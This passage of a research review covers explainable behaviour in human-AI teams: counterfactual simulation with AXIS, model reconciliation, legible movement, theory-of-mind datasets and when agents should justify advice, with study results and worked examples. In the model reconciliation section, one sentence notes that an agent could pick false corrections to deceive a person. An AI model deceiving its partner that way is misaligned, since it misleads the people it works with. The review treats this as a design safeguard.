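Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, using 22 questions and five language models. Each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness against an expert's account. It also used the explanation to predict the car's final goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the model alone and the second is for the model with AXIS.

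| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but this comparison favours AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues took AXIS's explanation from whichever round had the best combined score for correctness and preference, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. A real user would not know which round to pick.

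Predicting the goal is a fairer test because it wasn't used to choose the round. Goal predictions improved for four models, but only by three to five correct answers each out of 22. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved for two models and got worse for three. Without any explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of manoeuvres correctly, so some explanations were worse than none. Gyevnár and colleagues say a study with people should come next.

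AXIS had trouble when another driver behaved irrationally. In one scenario, vehicle 1 slows down as if to turn, then speeds up and goes straight, and vehicle 0 hits it. The language models assumed everyone would drive sensibly and never tested what would happen otherwise. This matters for human-AI teams because human partners make mistakes. The models also had trouble with vehicles hidden from view. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

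AXIS also has no direct way to separate a partner's action from the intention behind it. In one scenario, a car enters a roundabout without giving way because another car has moved to the outer lane, which suggests that the other car is about to leave. A "what if" command could keep the other car in the inner lane, but this would change both its position and what its position suggests. A fifth command that edited the first car's prediction about the other car, without changing anything on the road, would separate the two.

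### Explaining a pattern instead of a single choice

Someone who plays many rounds with an agent may care less about a single turn it made than about when it usually turns. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents an early method for answering such questions about teams of trained robots. The method looks for patterns in what the team did and doesn't simulate alternatives.

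The method starts by recording the trained team. It describes each moment with yes-or-no features that a user chose, such as whether a robot has detected a victim. It then counts how often each combination of actions leads from one description to another. For three search-and-rescue robots, this produces a graph with 63 states and 577 transitions, which is far too large for a person to read.

The method summarises the team's behaviour by finding the most probable route through the graph and listing who completes each task. In the paper's example, a drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire.

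It can also answer three kinds of question. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it finds the shortest logical rule that separates the states in which the rescue happens from those in which it doesn't. For "Why don't the robots clear the obstacle now?", it compares the current state with the states in which they do clear it. For "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?", it looks up the drone's most frequent relevant action.

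The rules at first included irrelevant conditions. Under one rule, the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire, although the fire has nothing to do with the rescue. Boggess and colleagues therefore filtered the rules to include only the robots and features that matter for the task. With four search-and-rescue robots, the filtered version answered the "when" question in 31 milliseconds, while the original version had not finished after an hour.

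In a study of 116 people, participants answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Participants averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with charts of the team's tasks and 0.9 with animations. The participants were onlookers, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help someone working alongside the robots.

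The method finds conditions that go together with an action, whether or not they caused it, which is a serious weakness for tracing a response to its cause. If the human in the kitchen always took a plate just as the soup timer ran out, we couldn't tell from the record which of the two made the agent go to the onions. The filter also relies on a designer to specify which robots cooperate on a task, so it may hide an influence that nobody expected. The rules are probably most useful for suggesting causes to test in simulation.

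### Explaining which joint plan the agent is following

A partner's action can also make an agent switch from one team plan to another. In the kitchen, the human could serve while the agent fills the second pot, or the other way round. If both cooks know these plans, the agent can explain its change in behavior by saying "I switched to the plan where you serve".

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed a way to find and explain a team's strategies. They group similar recordings of a team doing a task, treating each group as a strategy. For each strategy, they find landmarks, situations that every recording in the group passes through. A language model describes what happens between one landmark and the next, and the robot shows its partner pictures and this text before they begin the task.

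One of their tasks is a maze in which a person and a robot each have to collect a jewel. The jewels are behind doors that open only while someone stands on a button, so the two have to take turns helping each other. The robot recommends a strategy, but the person may follow another one, so the robot also estimates which strategy the person has chosen. After each move, it updates its estimate using Bayes' rule:

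new probability of a strategy = old probability × probability of the move under that strategy ÷ overall probability of the move.

The same calculation could show which action changed the kitchen agent's plan. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the human will serve. The human steps towards the plates and then takes one. Suppose each of these actions has a probability of 0.8 if the human is going to serve and 0.2 if not (these numbers are invented). The step raises the agent's estimate to 31%, and taking the plate raises it to 64%. If the agent switches plans above 50%, as in the earlier calculation, it switches when the human takes the plate. But without the step, taking the plate would have raised the estimate only to 31%, so a full explanation would mention both actions.

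Pandya and colleagues recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43. Each person saw landmark pictures, a video that paused at the landmarks, an ordinary video or no explanation. In the maze, people who saw either version of the landmarks finished their first game significantly faster than people who saw no explanation. The ordinary video brought no significant improvement. In a simpler task, where players only had to avoid bumping into each other, all three kinds of explanation helped.

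The participants then practised the different strategies and played with a new robot that chose one without announcing it. The earlier explanations no longer made a significant difference. Pandya and colleagues suggest that four rounds of practice had taught everyone enough to adapt. Each group also had only 7 to 14 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

### When partners have conflicting interests

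The two cooks share every reward, but in a *mixed-motive* setting, partners' interests only partly align. A message between them may be *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it neither reduces the sender's reward nor commits the sender to anything. Suppose each cook earned points only for the soups they served themselves. "I'll serve this one" might then be a trick to keep the other cook away from the pot. A counterfactual test could show that the message changed the agent's behaviour, but the explanation should also include whether the agent believed it.

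Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed three kinds of explanation. For the first two, they simulate the next turn many times with the action being explained held fixed, while the other players follow their usual policies. The first shows how well each player is likely to do, and the second shows what each of the others is most likely to do next. For the third, they let everyone act freely and calculate the correlation between players' results. A strong positive correlation suggests shared interests, and a strong negative one suggests rivalry.

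The researchers tried the explanations in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven European powers make and break alliances. They used a version where players communicate only through their moves. In one example, Austria helps Turkey defend Constantinople against Italy while attacking Venice. The explanation shows that Austria and Italy have conflicting interests, and that the move signals friendliness towards Turkey.

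Of the 23 *Diplomacy* players whose answers were analysed, 65% became more willing to choose the stronger strategy after seeing all three explanations together, and none became less willing. About 41% said they now better understood how their strategy affected friends and enemies, while 5% said the opposite.

Orner and colleagues also built a game in which three robbery suspects exchange private messages and then accuse or defend one another. Language models played the suspects, with personalities such as a con artist or an honest "simple person". Among the 33 people whose answers they analysed, 73% moved towards the message that the simulations favoured, and 59% moved towards the simulations' result for which suspect was friendlier. The explanations were therefore persuasive, but people might have followed them just as readily if the simulations had been wrong about a suspect.

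These explanations describe the predicted consequences of an action, so they don't identify which earlier message prompted it. To find that message, a designer could remove one message at a time from the conversation and rerun the simulations. Comparing the results for different senders would also show whether the agent responds to a message's content or to its sender.

### The cost of simulating in real time

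The first table in this section already needs 300 simulated games. Those may run quickly in a small kitchen, but Orner and colleagues found that sampling took a lot of computation in *Diplomacy*, and their run time grows in proportion to the number of samples. AXIS averages about five rounds, with two language model calls in most rounds and one more for the final explanation, or roughly ten calls in total. At one second per call, the agent would need about ten seconds to explain its turn, and the human would have put the soup on the serving counter by then.

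Some of the work can happen in advance. Pandya and colleagues find the strategies before anyone plays, and Boggess and colleagues build their graph before anyone asks a question. Once the graph was built, their filtered method answered a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots in under four seconds. An agent that keeps a running estimate of its partner's plan can also explain its response immediately, though only for causes the estimate covers. A full counterfactual test may have to wait until the end of the round.

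### When the simulation is wrong

A simulation can use the agent's real policy, but it has to rely on a model of the human. The accuracy of that model matters less for the agent's immediate reaction when the human takes the plate, but it becomes more important as the simulation continues and the agent responds to what the simulated human does next. For example, if the simulated human always serves promptly, the simulation won't show that the agent turns back when the human hesitates.

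Agents that work well with familiar people may also fail with new ones. Pandya and colleagues first tried a learned robot partner whose developers had reported success rates of 85% to 100% with four people who played with it repeatedly. In a pilot study with new players, the robot completed one of the strategies with only 25% of them. Simulations with the four experienced players would have misrepresented how the robot behaves with beginners.

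Language models add another problem because the same model can answer differently each time. To find a suspect's most probable action, Orner and colleagues made the model choose its most likely next word at every step, but this sometimes led to outcomes that were improbable at the model's normal level of randomness. They left this kind of explanation out of the study with the suspects.

Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes an agent that joins a team without having practised with it. In one simulated game, the agent helps to guard a fort. It combines logical rules about the game with small decision trees that predict what the other players will do, and uses both to answer questions. When asked why it didn't shoot an attacker earlier, it replies that the attacker was out of range and mentions the attacker's recent moves.

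Dodampegama and Sridharan tested how well their agent found the facts needed to explain its actions. It found all of them with its full set of rules, but only 34% without the rules it had learned during the experiments. Even then, every fact it gave was relevant, so a partner who heard one of these shorter explanations would have no obvious sign that anything was missing.

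## How does an agent find out what its partner has misunderstood?

An agent can compare its own understanding of the situation with its best estimate of its partner's, and look for the difference that makes its behaviour seem wrong. Knowing the true cause of an action isn't enough, because the partner may know it too. Suppose two pots each need one more onion, and the agent carries its onion past the near pot to the far one. A counterfactual test might show that the agent was responding to a soup that was one onion short, but the human can already see that. The human doesn't know that the near pot is broken, and the agent will seem to be wasting time until they find out.

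### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding what a partner has misunderstood. It applies to agents that plan by searching for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal using the fewest resources. The agent plans from a *model* of the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, achieves and uses up. The person judges the agent's plans by their own model of the agent. If the two models differ, a plan that is best in the agent's model may look like a mistake to the person. The agent explains the plan by correcting the person's model until the plan makes sense to them.

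In symbols, M_R is the agent's model, M_H is the person's model of the agent, and π* is the agent's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The agent's plan is the cheapest in its own model, so C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R). It needs explaining when

C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H).

A set of corrections E turns M_H into an updated model M′. The explanation is *complete* if

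C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

which means that the person can no longer think of a better plan. The complete explanation with the fewest corrections is the *minimally complete explanation*. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation in essentially this way.

Every correction has to agree with M_R, the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, an agent could choose corrections it knows are false and so deceive the person.

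Suppose the human in the kitchen is wrong about three things. They think that the near pot works, that soup takes 15 time steps to cook when it takes 20, and that there are four clean plates when there are two. The near pot is 3 steps away and the far pot is 8. The table shows how long the human would expect each option to take, from now until the soup is cooked, after different corrections:

| What the agent corrects | Using the near pot | Using the far pot |
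|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 23 |
| The cooking time | 23 | 28 |
| The number of plates | 18 | 23 |
| The state of the near pot | Impossible | 23 |

The agent only needs to say "The near pot is broken." The human is also wrong about the cooking time and the plates, but the near pot would still look five steps faster if the agent corrected only those two mistakes.

The agent finds this answer by trying small sets of corrections before larger ones. When Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences between the models, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. In one set of tests, the agent needed to correct only two or three of ten differences in the block-stacking problems, but four or five of five in the delivery problems.

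A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this may wonder why the robot tucks in its arm, and "I have to tuck in my arm before I move" answers that. If the person later learns that the robot also has to crouch, they will expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. The robot could prevent this by explaining from the start that moving requires a crouch and that tucking in its arm produces one. For cooks who will play fifty rounds together, the longer explanation is probably worth giving.

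The same plan can also have several minimal explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of them more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting the corrections in each explanation doesn't capture that preference.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach with people in a follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one experiment, 22 people played the part of a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Participants who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those asked to keep it short mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

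In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. People who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. But everyone could ask for one, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without explanations.

### Spreading the corrections over the task

A long list of corrections at the start is hard to remember, and many of them won't matter until later. In the kitchen, the number of clean plates doesn't affect the choice of pot, but the human may wonder about it when the agent stops to wash a plate. The agent could mention the pot as it walks past and the plates when it reaches the sink.

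*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents three versions of this idea. A later correction can make an earlier action look wrong, so the strictest version chooses corrections that keep everything the robot has done so far making sense. A looser version explains only the next action, assuming a busy person won't look back. In the third version, if the person's model contains several equally good plans, the robot only has to match one of them, so it doesn't explain why it went left around the table when going right would have taken just as long.

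They tested these with people supervising a simulated Mars rover. The introduction left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera. Participants watched 30 actions and marked the questionable ones while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random, and the rest were part of a sensible plan.

| How the corrections arrived | Accuracy | Actions marked questionable (2 really were) |
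|---|---|---|
| Spread out, three versions | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split up at random | 75% | 8.8 |

Splitting the explanation at random did worse than giving it all at once, so the advantage seems to come from putting each correction next to the action it explains. The robot didn't necessarily say less overall. In the task that participants saw, it made 6, 5 and 3 corrections in the three versions, compared with 5 when it explained everything at once.

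The results come from 94 of the 150 people recruited. Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded the other 56 for giving invalid responses, such as missing the two random actions. Because they excluded so many people for doing badly at the task being measured, the real differences could be larger or smaller than those reported.

Spreading corrections out makes clear which action each one refers to. Whether a correction is worth an interruption depends on how much it is likely to improve the partner's next decision.

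### Acting so that nobody needs an explanation

An agent can also avoid the mismatch by changing its behaviour. The survey *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) distinguishes several ways to do this. *Explicable* behaviour is what the person expects from the agent, given their model of it. *Legible* behaviour reveals the agent's goal. For example, an agent might be heading for onions that lie next to the plates. If it walks straight towards them, it does what people expect, but the human can't tell whether it is going for the onions or the plates. If it swings out to the onion side first, its path is a little odd but its goal is obvious.

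Expected behaviour isn't always possible. No amount of consideration for the human will let the agent cook soup in a broken pot. When it is possible, it can be expensive. In their 2018 experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues compared the robot's best plans with the plans people would expect and with compromises between the two:

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
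|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the person expects | 16 | 0 |

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) had already described a planner that weighs the burden of explaining against the cost of the plan while it chooses a plan. The averages above can roughly illustrate this choice. Suppose making one correction is as bad as adding *a* units to the cost of the plan. The total is then 5.5 + 2.5*a* if the robot follows its best plan and explains it, 8.5 + *a* if it compromises, and 16 if it does what the person expects. The first option is best if *a* is below 2, the second if *a* is between 2 and 7.5, and the third if *a* is higher. The three averages come from partly different sets of maps, so the exact thresholds don't mean much. But explanations have to be quite burdensome before it makes sense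 for the robot to nearly triple the cost of its plan to avoid them.

The saving is also smaller than it looks, because people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot did what they should have expected. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, which their scoring encouraged because it deducted 5 points for an explanation and 20 for a wrong judgement. People also may not recognise the best route on their own map, because they aren't perfect planners.

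Some actions inform the person as a side effect. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a robot takes a route on which it opens a door, so it doesn't have to explain the door's state, though it still has to say that a corridor is blocked. The kitchen agent could press the near pot's switch as it goes by to show the human that nothing happens. This takes an extra step and works only if the human is watching.

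### How well people read an agent's movements

People are often bad at reading movement that isn't designed for them. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the person wants and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, the person can't tell from the movement which one the robot has guessed.

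Their robot gives each possible movement a score for readability:

log P(movement | the person wants the tissue) − log P(movement | the person wants the cup).

A high score means the movement would make much more sense as a way to reach the tissue than as a way to reach the cup. The robot multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to a score for getting closer to the tissue. With a weight of zero, it takes the direct route.

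In a simulation with 20 people and two possible targets, participants identified the robot's guess in 54% of trials with direct movement, barely better than chance, and in 96% to 99% with readable movement. Some of them found the most readable setting too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people used 27% less joystick effort when the movement was readable, but the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

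Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that a person could find such a mistake harder to ignore, because the robot would be steering firmly towards the wrong object. But the person would probably notice the mistake sooner.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built agents that predict how a human partner will interpret their behavior, and tested them in experiments with roughly 1,000 people. In their example, a person and an AI need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is the tool closest to the person. An AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make the longer trip to the extinguisher. If the person watches the AI and adapts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them, which is quicker for the team.

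To model how people move, Yu and colleagues recorded 190 people playing a simple grid game and trained a program on their moves. The program correctly predicted 79% of moves by people outside the training data, compared with 45% under the assumption that everyone takes the shortest path. The researchers then modelled a person who watches the AI and uses Bayes' rule to update a guess about its goal, treating the AI as if it moved the way people do.

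Next, 300 people watched recordings and guessed which goal each player was heading for. They were right only 55% to 60% of the time when the AI had not been trained to be readable. They did clearly better when it had been, and best when that training used the realistic model of human movement.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI designs. The person and the AI could each go to a star or a triangle, couldn't communicate, and scored only if they chose the same shape. The AI that modelled its partner's beliefs did significantly better than the others, including one that used Carroll and colleagues' approach of modelling human behaviour but not human beliefs. In one layout, the belief-modelling AI immediately moved up to signal the star, and 10 of its 12 partners went there too. An AI trained only with copies of itself moved down without indicating a goal,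 and 5 of its 13 partners chose the same shape as it did. Yu and colleagues picked that layout to show a large difference, and the two AIs did about equally well in another layout.

In their simulations, the belief-modelling AI did better than the alternatives when its partner tried to read its intentions, averaging 0.77 against 0.66 for the best alternative. It did worse when the partner ignored it, averaging 0.58 against 0.63. Signalling only helps if the partner is watching, and a human cook who is busy chopping may not be.

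Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared readable movement with saying the goal aloud. Which works better probably depends on the message. A path can show which of two objects the agent wants without making anyone listen, but it is a poor way to tell someone that soup takes 20 steps to cook. Movement also has to be clear to everyone who sees it, and *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) notes that most research on legible decisions has involved one agent and one human observer.

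### When the agent is wrong about the person

All these methods depend on what the agent thinks the person believes. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the agent had the person's model in the same format as its own, and acknowledged that a real agent would have to learn it. If the kitchen agent wrongly thinks the human knows about the broken pot, model reconciliation will produce no explanation.

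*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to give explanations that work for every model the person might have. An agent unsure whether the human had heard about the pot would mention it. However, the more uncertain the agent is, the more it will tell people what they already know.

A person's question can also reveal what they have misunderstood. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. If someone asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", they evidently think it has seen one. A language model compares the question with the robot's records of the objects it recognises, the objects it can currently see, and the actions it can perform. The robot then explains the first relevant mismatch, so it never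 needs a full model of the person.

The person can then disagree. Suppose the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open. The person may reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the robot changes its record. The 2017 method only moves the person's model towards the agent's, which is the wrong direction when the agent is mistaken. But the person may also be wrong, and a robot that accepts every correction will record their errors.

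Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained all the cases in which the robot hadn't detected an object, and 79% of those in which a condition for an action wasn't met. Many of the failures occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the 79% to 92%. The system hasn't been tested in a user study yet, and it can't help someone who has misunderstood but doesn't ask.

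In that case, the agent can state its guess before acting on it, as in "I think you are about to serve", so that the human can correct it in time. If the guess is right, the human doesn't have to reply.

### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, found no improvement in team performance when people could see the agent's guess about them. They recruited 313 people and analysed data from 279. Each participant played a worker walking to one of four stations, and an AI "fetcher" had to work out which station it was and bring the right tool. Whenever the worker stepped away from a station, the fetcher lowered the probability it assigned to that station.

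One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by pressing a button, and a third couldn't see it at all. Everyone played four scenarios three times each. The groups did not differ significantly in steps taken (p = 0.97), time (p = 0.93) or reported workload (p = 0.24).

The paper offers only weak evidence for its subtitle's claim that sharing beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration. Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11), so the claim rests on written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the people who never saw the fetcher's guesses, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. This suggests that the display helped people understand the fetcher, but people who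 had been looking at its guesses would naturally write more about them.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have briefly overloaded people or that some misread it. Another possible reason is that people could do little with it. A worker who saw that the fetcher had the wrong station in mind couldn't say "No, station 3" and could only keep walking to the right one, which they were going to do anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose partner can answer back.

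### Can a language model tell what a partner is thinking?

An agent could skip some of these questions if language models could reliably infer what people have understood. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, built a dataset to test whether they can. They recorded 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, a classic exercise in which a guide has a map with a route on it and a follower has to draw that route on a map that lacks it. The pairs communicated by text chat, and in about half the sessions the guide could also see the drawing as it progressed.

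The dataset covers 2,987 actions, each labelled by the person who took it. Participants recorded how clear the team's goal was to them, whether they thought their partner had understood, and why they had acted, for example to carry out an agreed plan or to repair a mistake. They chose most labels after the session, using screenshots and short voice notes from three points during the task as reminders.

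Chen and colleagues then asked six language models to predict a person's labels for the next action from what had happened so far. The results below are for three of the models in sessions where the guide could see the drawing. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy for guides, then followers.

| Model | Team goal | Partner's understanding | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41%, 72% | 37%, 75% | 29%, 60% |
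| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 48%, 75% | 51%, 76% | 27%, 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the dataset | 37%, 81% | 40%, 84% | 28%, 65% |

People's own reasons were the hardest to predict, and guides were harder to predict than followers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a guide does more planning and monitoring that never appears in the chat, while a follower's thinking stays close to the guide's instructions. Newer models may do better, but even the correct labels were only slightly useful for predicting behaviour. Giving them to GPT-5.5 raised its accuracy on the type of action a follower would take next from 56% to 58%.

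The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because people judged that their partner had understood in about 71% of actions in test sessions of this kind (guides and followers combined). A program that always predicted that the partner had understood would score close to GPT-5.5 and Claude on followers, and would probably beat all three models on guides.

People thought their partner had misunderstood in only 3% to 4% of actions, so a model could miss every misunderstanding and still score well overall. Those few actions matter most to an agent deciding whether to mention the broken pot.

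## When is an explanation worth the interruption?

An explanation is worth the interruption if it improves the partner's next decisions enough to justify the attention it takes. Any attention the human gives the agent is taken away from the human's own part of the task. Suppose the agent saves the human 30 seconds of work in a round, and each of its messages takes two seconds to read. If it explains 20 of its choices, the human spends 40 seconds reading and would have been better off working alone. This is the displacement problem, in which the human follows the agent's work instead of doing the work the agent was supposed to free them to do. It is worst when the human is busiest, which is also when an agent's help is most useful.

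For a single message, the trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the message improves the partner's next action, g the gain to the team if it does, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should speak if

p × g > c.

In the broken pot example, if there is a 30% chance that the human is about to carry an onion to the pot and waste 10 time steps, a warning saves 3 steps on average, so it is worth giving if listening takes one step. If the human is washing plates and there is only a 2% chance that they will go to that pot next, the warning saves 0.2 steps on average and can wait.

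In practice the agent knows neither p nor g, so it needs a substitute that it can calculate.

### A rule for when to speak

Luebbers and colleagues built such a rule for their treasure-hunting drones. The idea came from an earlier experiment with an augmented-reality version of Minesweeper. Sudden changes in the recommended path frustrated the players (Tabrez, 2024, *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*). They thought the system lacked confidence, and they wanted explanations.

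An agent can do fine without ever justifying its advice if little depends on the advice or if people accept it without scrutiny. Luebbers and colleagues think the second condition rarely holds when the situation is uncertain. Justifying every piece of advice irritates people, who also respond less and less to repeated messages. The rule is meant to identify the moments when a justification is most useful, by measuring two differences between the plan the agent recommends and the plan the person probably has in mind.

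The *reward gap*, D, is the difference between what each side expects to gain:

D = |reward the agent expects from its recommended plan − reward the person expects from their own plan|.

The *path gap*, T, measures how different the two routes are. It takes every square that is on one route but not the other, and adds up

T = sum of δ^d over those squares,

where d is the square's distance from the person and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Nearby squares therefore count for more, because people care more about changes close to them. (Luebbers and colleagues write γ instead of δ, but they also use γ for one of the weights below.)

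The value of a justification, V, is the largest of three weighted scores:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT).

The designer chooses the weights α, β, γ and κ, and a penalty C for the interruption. The agent gives a justification if V − C > 0.

Consider two cases with invented numbers, both with α = β = 1, γ = κ = 0.7, δ = 0.5 and C = 1. In each, the old recommendation was expected to yield 6 treasures by the end of the game and the new one is expected to yield 6.5, so D is 0.5. In the first case, the drones had been sending the player three squares east and now recommend going three squares west. The routes share no squares, so T = 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1.75. In the second case, the routes follow the same corridor until the far end, where each has one square of its own, about five squares away, so T is about 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06.

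| | New route goes the opposite way | New route splits off five squares ahead |
|---|---|---|
| αD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| βT | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| γD + κT | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| V (the largest) | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Justify, if C = 1? | Yes | No |

Staying quiet makes sense in the second case because the player will walk down the corridor anyway, and the drones may change their recommendation again before the split.

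The third score matters when both gaps are moderate. If D and T were both 0.8, neither would be enough alone, but their combined score would be 1.12.

### What the two gaps leave out

D and T measure how surprising a recommendation is likely to be, which isn't quite the same as how much a justification would help. Suppose the kitchen agent recommends the far pot because the near one is broken. The agent expects a soup in the far pot to earn 20 points, and the human expects the same from the near pot. D compares these two forecasts, so it is zero even though the human's forecast is wrong and their plan would earn nothing. The rule can still detect the problem because the routes to the two pots differ, which makes T large.

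T has the opposite weakness. It would be just as large if both pots worked and it made no difference which one the human used. The rule might then interrupt the human with a justification that couldn't improve the result.

The cost C could also be more precise. Luebbers and colleagues say it depends heavily on the task and on how the agent communicates, and they tune it once for each kind of task. But how much an interruption disrupts someone also changes from moment to moment. Interruptions are less disruptive at the boundaries between tasks, according to research reviewed in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026). *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of 18 people in which timing accounted for 40% of the variance in whether they accepted an assistant's interventions. They accepted identical suggestions three times more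 often at moments they considered appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, than at inappropriate ones, such as the middle of a task.

The kitchen agent could easily vary C, setting it low while the human waits for soup to cook and high while they are carrying something. If C rose to 2, the agent would hold back even the justification for going the opposite way. But waiting to explain can also waste the human's time, since they may walk east in the meantime and have to come back.

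### Did the timing help?

Luebbers and colleagues tested the timing of the drones' justifications with ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students watched videos of three 21-turn games. In one, the drones justified their advice every turn, in another every four turns, and in the third whenever the rule triggered a justification. The video paused at moments when the drones could offer a justification, and the students rated how useful one would be, from 1 to 5.

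| Timing | Justifications | Average usefulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| The rule | 5 | 4.16 | 0.74 |

Both versions in the last two rows gave five justifications, so the difference in their ratings must come from timing or from differences between the games. The low rating for justifying every turn is harder to interpret. It may only mean that most turns are poor moments for a justification, and turns picked at regular intervals would be poor about as often.

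This is good evidence that the rule finds moments when people want a justification, at least in the opinion of ten experts. It is weaker evidence that the interruption was worth it, because the students weren't playing and the video had stopped, so a justification didn't distract them from anything.

The second experiment had real players, but it didn't compare different timings. Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people online and analysed data from 91. Each played two rounds of 60 turns in a maze with 25 buried treasures. On each turn, they could move one square or dig. The drones marked a recommended route in green, and the rule decided when they should justify a change. One group got no justifications, and the other four groups each got a different kind:

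- *Global policy*: a sentence comparing how many treasures the player would find in total on the new route and on the old one.
- *Local policy*: a sentence comparing how many moves each route would take to reach the next treasure.
- *Global environment*: a map of the whole maze coloured by the chance of finding treasure in each place, alternating between the old chances and the new ones.
- *Local environment*: the same display, but only for the two places that the old and new routes led to.

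The first two compare the results of following the advice, and the other two show the evidence behind it.

| | Global policy | Local policy | Global environment | Local environment | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Treasures found | 9.28 | 8.47 | 7.00 | 7.78 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.30 | 1.40 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.90 |

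Players in the two policy groups combined followed the advice significantly more often, found more treasures and, despite having more to read, moved faster than players who got no justifications. The combined environment groups did not differ significantly from the group without justifications in how often they followed the advice or how many treasures they found. So an explanation has to be quick to use as well as timed well.

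On turns when the drones gave a justification, players in the policy groups followed the advice 55.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% at equivalent moments in the group without justifications. Luebbers and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. The gap over the whole game was larger, at 83.1% against 70.5%, possibly because a player who accepts a new route keeps following it for several turns after the justification has gone.

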